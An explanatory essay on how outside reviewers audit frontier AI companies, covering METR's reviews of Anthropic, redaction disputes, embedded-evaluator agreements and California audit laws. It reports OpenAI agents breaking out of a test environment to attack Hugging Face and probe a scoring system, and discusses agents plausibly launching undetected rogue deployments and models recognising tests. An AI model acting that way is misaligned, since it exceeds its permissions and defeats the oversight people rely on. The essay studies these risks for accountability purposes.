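*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs, at minimum, the ability to query the model. The model's answers are direct evidence about the system under review, whereas documents only describe it. Reviewers can also repeat queries easily and use the same methods on models of any design, and the company takes less risk than it would by handing over the weights. This is compatible with the argument by Casper and colleagues that querying alone is insufficient. But *From Transparency to Accountability*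 also states that the results of black-box audits, which rely only on queries, are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. This claim is too strong, because the guarantee fails if the model recognises the test or if the company gives reviewers a different version from the one its customers use.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can know how much confidence its findings deserve. The levels apply to the audit, not the company, so an audit at a high level could still find that a company is unsafe.

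- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice when they wrote. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. They recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to rely on the company's statements. The auditor can draw conclusions about risks across the company as well as in one model. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
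- **AAL-3** requires the auditor to take still less for granted and to examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- **AAL-4** lets the auditor rule out the possibility that the company has deceived it about anything significant.

Auditing the whole company rather than one model matters because a model can do harm before it is released. An auditor who examined only OpenAI's public products in early July 2026 would have had no reason to inspect the test environment from which its agents then attacked Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole.

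Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor at a lower level can accept the company's logs as genuine, but to rule out deception, an auditor would have to establish that the logs are complete, that the model under test is the one in use, and that the company has not hidden another training run. The company would also want proof that the auditor could not leak its weights or trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day analyse or summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see, but someone would have to check those systems too. They call for research funding and pilot audits to develop such methods.

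Audits also go out of date, because companies change models and the software around them so often that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically if an assumption stops being true. They also want continuous monitoring of the parts that change fastest, which would require auditors to have a lasting presence at the company.

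### The May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk argument

Three METR reviews from 2026 show what access adds. The first of the three examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, and METR also used information from an earlier review.

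METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. One of its main objections was that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. In a survey of 20 people, that mistake could turn "19 said no and one didn't answer" into "all 20 said no", and readers who have only a summary can't recount the answers.

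A careful reader of the public report could have raised METR's objection to the argument itself. Anthropic had considered whether a model could fully automate research, but had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate AI research well before then.

If METR had relied only on the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with its conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release. METR had tested the model itself and found it incapable of research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. Inside access therefore helped METR to criticise Anthropic's evidence, but METR accepted the conclusion partly on evidence that anyone could look for.

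METR published two versions of this review. The original assesses the risk report as METR received it, including the survey error. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR told readers to use the original and promised another update if the final changes affected its opinions.

METR was right to publish both versions of its review. Reviewers should let a company correct factual mistakes, but if METR had published only the updated version, which reviewed the improved argument, readers might never have learned how weak the first argument was. Companies could then have reviewers improve their arguments for free and take credit for the result.

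Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. According to the updated review, METR had seen some of this evidence in other projects but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what had been withheld from the public.

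### The August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Access can also help outsiders establish what happened after something goes wrong, as it did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration on 26 August, which its *Featured Research* lists as a partnership. OpenAI and Redwood Research published reports of their own the same day.

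METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, so outsiders shouldn't get credit for every figure. But with METR's report, readers no longer had to rely on OpenAI alone to learn how large the incident was or how the agents had worked together.

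METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. This matters because a company that thought its agents were trying to steal the answers might just hide the answers better, which would not prevent an attack on the scoring system.

The finding about purpose is less certain than the message counts, because investigators have to infer an agent's purpose from what it did and wrote, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour. METR called its investigation "brief" in the title. It also needed OpenAI's cooperation to study the agents' reasoning, because Hugging Face could not have supplied that reasoning.

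### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps a company build better AI, which then helps even more, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the findings.

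Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on the efficiency of its training methods, figures on computing power and staff numbers, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two of Anthropic's researchers met METR's staff often to explain the data. Anthropic refused a small number of requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

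Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. This was their overall judgement of the evidence, including material they couldn't publish. Some members disagreed.

The public report does contain one calculation that supports the estimate. It works as follows:

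1. Anthropic combines each model's results on many tests into one score, using its own version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI.
2. METR placed the models on a timeline. For a model that Anthropic had not released, an important date was the day when most employees could start using it.
3. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.
4. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one.

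For example, if the index had been rising by 10 points a year, it would now be rising by 19. Anthropic would make nearly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for this figure was 1.5 to 2.8. But as Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the versions it tried fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean progress had hardly accelerated, so the published scores alone are fairly weak support for a doubling.

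Access made a visible difference to the result. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People who saw only the released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the powerful Claude Mythos, and then returned to its normal pace. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models make that argument untenable. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI.)

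The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

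Staff also estimated, in informal polls on the messaging service Slack, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees had answered with little effort, and a person can work much faster without the company advancing at the same rate. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent writing code and half waiting for results. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project still takes about 54 per cent of its original time (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12), so it is only about 1.8 times as fast overall. These proportions are invented, but the example shows how staff could work 12 times as fast while the company advances only about twice as fast.

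METR listed reasons why its estimate could be too high:

- It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI.
- The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and messier work may not have accelerated as much.
- Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would exaggerate any later increase.

The estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR added that gains on the index have sometimes understated models' real-world effects.

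METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view. A reviewer with less access might have stopped at one of the earlier views.

### Comparing Anthropic's public and private reports

METR's strongest finding about Anthropic's openness appeared in a companion document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review covered the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026, and Anthropic also gave METR the private version.

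The threshold at issue, in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is meant to give early warning of danger. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, not to more computing power or other resources.

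In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

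The public statement was narrowly accurate, because 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would naturally have concluded that Anthropic was comfortably below its threshold, when it was almost there. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Outsiders could not have discovered how close Anthropic was to the threshold by comparing public documents.

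Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, replied on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that this model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. On 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

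Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the statements in the system card and the prospectus can both be true. The system card covered one model, while the prospectus gave the company's view of its overall progress and of the models it expected to build. The policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. But someone who read only the system card would have been misled about the company's position.

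Anthropic had already told investors in an earlier version of the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so METR's report did not necessarily force the change. Neither the system card nor the prospectus included the full analysis McCandlish had promised or the evidence missing from METR's public report.

### What readers have to take on trust

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic kept METR's main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

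Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what had caused the acceleration would give rivals a "roadmap" and so increase the danger that METR was worried about. He also called the details commercially sensitive.

The safety argument is reasonable. If a way of using AI has doubled the speed of research, publishing the method would probably help competitors copy it. But a company that only wanted to protect its profits would remove much the same information and could give the same explanation, so outsiders can't tell how much was removed for each reason. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

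When a company redacts evidence, outside critics can assess only what remains. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. Ord argued that, after allowing for that jump, the published scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted.

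Shlegeris may well be right, since METR said the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But Ord can't answer a reply that relies on evidence he will never see. Even with full access, he might not have been persuaded, because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Outsiders can still test part of the finding. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. Other outsiders have less data to work with. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly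 exaggerate how well AI does real research. He used little or nothing from Anthropic because, he writes, it has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

More access clearly made METR better informed. METR found the miscounted survey answer, the difference between the public and private risk reports, and the effect of unreleased models on the trend. But good criticism also has to let other people find the critic's mistakes, and the November assessment did this less well than Stein-Perlman's reading of public system cards, because anyone can look up the passages he relied on and show where he went too far.

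Readers therefore have to judge whether METR deserves their trust. Its record is encouraging. In May it criticised Anthropic's evidence even though it agreed with the conclusion, and in November it reported its own team's disagreements. The finding itself is less reassuring than it might seem, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and some investors would welcome news that its progress had doubled. The admission may not have gone against the company's interests, which is often what makes people believe one.

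Readers who can't see the evidence would have more reason to believe METR if someone independent of both METR and Anthropic had examined that evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give full reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena METR's complete report. A regulator or congressional committee could then hire other experts to look for errors, though the public still couldn't check the findings directly.

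Some claims can be checked with much less disclosure. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training begins. There is some reason to believe the announcement, because the company had also mentioned a delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A reviewer with access to the training schedule could publicly confirm both dates without revealing anything about how Anthropic trains its models.

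## Can reviewers stay independent of the companies they review?

A reader who can't see a reviewer's evidence needs to know how much control the company had over the reviewer. A company may choose and pay the reviewer, limit what the reviewer sees, and edit what the reviewer publishes. A company that gives up one of these powers can still keep the others. For example, an unpaid reviewer may still need the company's permission to publish, or may be free to publish but have seen very little.

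### The Gujarat audit experiment

Some of the clearest evidence on choosing and paying reviewers comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the regulator.

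The system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could review a plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably reporting some measurements they had never taken.

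Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's own.
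- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system. The researchers also sent the same colleges to a sample of those plants, so they could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59 per cent did.

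The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, and they reported more truthfully when the plant neither chose nor paid them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with more honest ones.

Average pollution at the plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the owners of those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

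Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on each other. If auditors earned more but nobody rechecked their work, plants could still bribe them. If the colleges rechecked readings but plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still attract business. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

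The finding about incentives applies most directly when an AI developer both picks and pays its reviewers. Qualified auditors who risked losing their certification still skewed their reports when a client could take its business elsewhere. Reviewers of AI companies may have stronger reputations to protect, which is a reason to expect less distortion but doesn't rule it out.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI companies. A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring the chimney's smoke again, but no comparable instrument can check a judgement that a model poses low risk. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, enough to assign them at random, whereas few organisations can review a frontier developer. Plants in the experiment also kept some control over what auditors saw, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could run its pollution controls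 harder on the day. AI developers have much more control, because a reviewer cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer provides it.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR takes no payment from AI companies, so it avoids the Gujarat auditors' financial conflict. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It therefore doesn't need the companies' goodwill to fund its work, but it still depends on them for access to unreleased models.

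METR's Frontier Risk Report shows how this dependence affects a review. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to detect and stop it. METR expected that robustness to become substantially easier to achieve within months.

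The companies could not veto the public report. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. A week before publication, METR sent all four companies a draft of the public version as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval for the whole text.

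METR was unusually open about the weaknesses of this arrangement. Any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then left. Each company could also use this option to avoid a bad result, and METR had to keep that in mind while negotiating over what to include.

Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR disclosed redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting them. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without notice to the reader.

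METR also withheld some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it listed this among the effects of needing good working relationships with the companies. A reviewer should leave out claims it can't defend, but if it demands stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, its report will be too favourable even if every sentence is true.

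For similar reasons, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A company that came out worst might refuse to take part again. Yet such comparisons would help customers and regulators see which company most needed to improve.

METR stood by its conclusions, and by admitting these compromises it helped readers judge them. Most of the compromises would not appear in a contract. If a reviewer already avoids statements that might end the relationship, the effect can be the same as if the company had a veto.

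The terms also varied between projects. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. In September, METR assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could accelerate AI research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. A reader therefore needs to check the terms of each review, even when the reviewer is the same.

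The investigation of the Hugging Face attack raised the same problem in more urgent circumstances. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They later revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

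METR and Redwood said OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The worry is reasonable, because a developer could refuse the next investigation, but it meant that OpenAI influenced the report without having to threaten anyone.

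### The dispute over what embedded evaluators could publish

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei said such evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman promised employee-like access, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed, according to two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. As late as 5 October, they said, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators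 had progressed.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

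Anthropic's reply confirms the report for new evaluators. OpenAI's reply describes a looser rule than the one METR disclosed in June, which required OpenAI's staff to approve the whole post. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause can let the developer block publication of a finding that is itself confidential.

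The companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A reviewer who works with several developers may learn how each trains its models, and could accidentally pass on something valuable. Anthropic also argues that some details of its safety work could help malicious people. A reviewer who holds many companies' secrets also becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

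However, the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a developer discovered a training method that made its models much more capable but harder to monitor, rivals would want the method, and the public would need to know that the models were harder to monitor. A reviewer might describe the problem without describing the method, but the reviewer and the developer could easily disagree about how much detail would give the method away. The contract therefore needs to state who settles such disagreements and what the reviewer may tell the public about them.

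### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They received company computers, office space and use of internal systems. Anthropic's staff could talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The six did not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture.

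Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was redacted. For METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, by contrast, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The narrower rule gives METR more protection, though a category such as training methods could still cover much of the evidence about a model's risks.

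METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, which Reuters describes as follows:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Middle | More internal information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

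SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said that after the review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish, which gives SecureBio a reason to please the company. If SecureBio found the chapter badly wrong, it would need Anthropic's approval to publish its criticism just as Anthropic was about to decide whether to promote it. Nothing suggests that SecureBio has softened its criticism, but it would be in a stronger position if Anthropic had to base that decision on criteria both sides had agreed in advance.

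The lowest tier also falls short of Anthropic's own standard. Infobae reports that the company listed four conditions for evaluating frontier models: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restriction. An evaluator that needs approval to publish does not meet the last one. Anthropic says new reviewers need time to learn how its models work and build a working relationship. That is a good reason for a company to comment on and correct mistakes in a draft, but it could do so without the power to block publication.

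The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, in September, was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide points out that this relationship conflicts with a rule in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter against evaluators having other significant business with the companies they review. More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by mid-October, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models.

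Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. He is right, but if a harsh report led Anthropic to end its wider partnership with Accenture, Accenture could lose far more than the evaluation fee. Faculty may still do honest work, and a large consulting firm can offer many more staff than a small nonprofit. But the Gujarat auditors were also qualified, and they underreported pollution when the plants they audited chose and paid them.

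Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its independence. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank examiner works for the regulator, and the bank doesn't select the examiner or decide whether the examinations continue.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations with considerably different assignments: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which studies what models compute internally; METR; and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding models.

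| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A six-week pilot from early December |
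| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement for METR to test its systems for monitoring models. Mowshowitz likens Goodfire's assignment to contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's findings may make the models safer, but a project meant mainly for the developer's researchers is more like consulting than an audit, and the public shouldn't give it the same weight as Apollo's or METR's work.

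Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and office space. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

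The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will be able to test at least one. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment, and the company's internal models may be more capable than anything it sells. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its testers while the released models did not, its public report could cover only the released ones, and readers could come away with a better impression of OpenAI than Transluce had.

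OpenAI has softened this restriction by agreeing that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to the committee. The committee can therefore learn about a problem that company managers would prefer to hide. But it is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the public cannot know whether it acts on what it reads.

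Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It describes the pilot as a first step, which Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### The attestation rule

OpenAI also limits how assessors can use information from its staff. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI officially confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

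For example, suppose an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had switched off a monitoring system for a week. The engineer and the week are invented, but under the rule Apollo would have three options:

1. It could ask OpenAI to confirm the statement, and publish it if OpenAI agreed.
2. It could look for other evidence, such as logs with a week missing, and publish what that evidence showed.
3. If OpenAI declined to confirm the statement and Apollo found no other evidence, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions. It could not report what the engineer had said.

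There is a sensible argument for the rule. An employee might have misunderstood why the monitor was off, or might not know that another system had replaced it. Unlike a remark over lunch, a formal statement also commits the company, which could face legal trouble if the statement turned out to be false.

The rule protects OpenAI most when an outsider most needs help from staff. Employees can tell a reviewer about a manager's spoken instruction to drop a test, for example, but the reviewer can't confirm it from documents. A request for attestation could reveal who had talked, particularly if few people knew. Staff might therefore say less, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn.

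OpenAI also limits Apollo's interviews to an approved list of employees. Boise State Public Radio reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps a reviewer who already knows whom to ask for, but does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

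METR had proposed a different approach on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and to let evaluators publish promptly and disclose limits on their access. Reviewers could use these interviews without believing everything they heard, by labelling claims as employees' accounts, seeking other evidence and printing the company's denials, as newspapers do.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives it some useful protection. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. If Apollo uses that right fully, readers will at least know which questions it could not answer. However, the limit on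 redactions is weak because most embarrassing information about an internal system is also confidential, so a company rarely needs to admit that a finding embarrasses it.

### What laws and accords require

A company could end any of these arrangements unless a law or contract stopped it. OpenAI said its agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in late September. The one-page accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but Reuters reports that it doesn't specify how companies should conduct the reviews, so a company could satisfy it with METR's terms at Anthropic or much weaker ones.

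California has begun to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Under AB 1405, anyone who audits whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law will have to register with California from January 2029. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an auditor may not have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also can't review its own earlier work or assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at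 the company for the matter being audited. The auditor's report must describe the audit's limitations and say whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

These rules could exclude an auditor that has a large business partnership with the developer, depending on how strictly the state applies the word "reasonably". But they may not cover every kind of review. For instance, a study of how much AI is speeding up a company's research might not count as an audit of compliance with state law.

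SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation, or IVO. To qualify, an auditor must show the state that it has the expertise to assess AI risks. It must then report every year on its methods and any funding that might affect its independence. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an IVO's audit of the company is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A Mondaq article calls the phrase unclear but says courts might treat an audit as a point in the developer's favour.

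On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to publish the requirements for IVOs by May 2027. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether to place IVOs inside frontier developers and have them verify the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. If California made either measure compulsory, it would limit a developer's power to refuse a review, which current laws do not restrict.

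Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could cause harm on a very large scale. They can skip this step if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. Signing the code is voluntary, and the second exception could apply often because so few qualified evaluators are available.

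### Who else could choose and pay reviewers

Licensing is the most popular alternative among American lawmakers. The state sets safety outcomes, then licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed this idea under the name "regulatory markets". Its supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials do, and that competition would push them to improve their standards.

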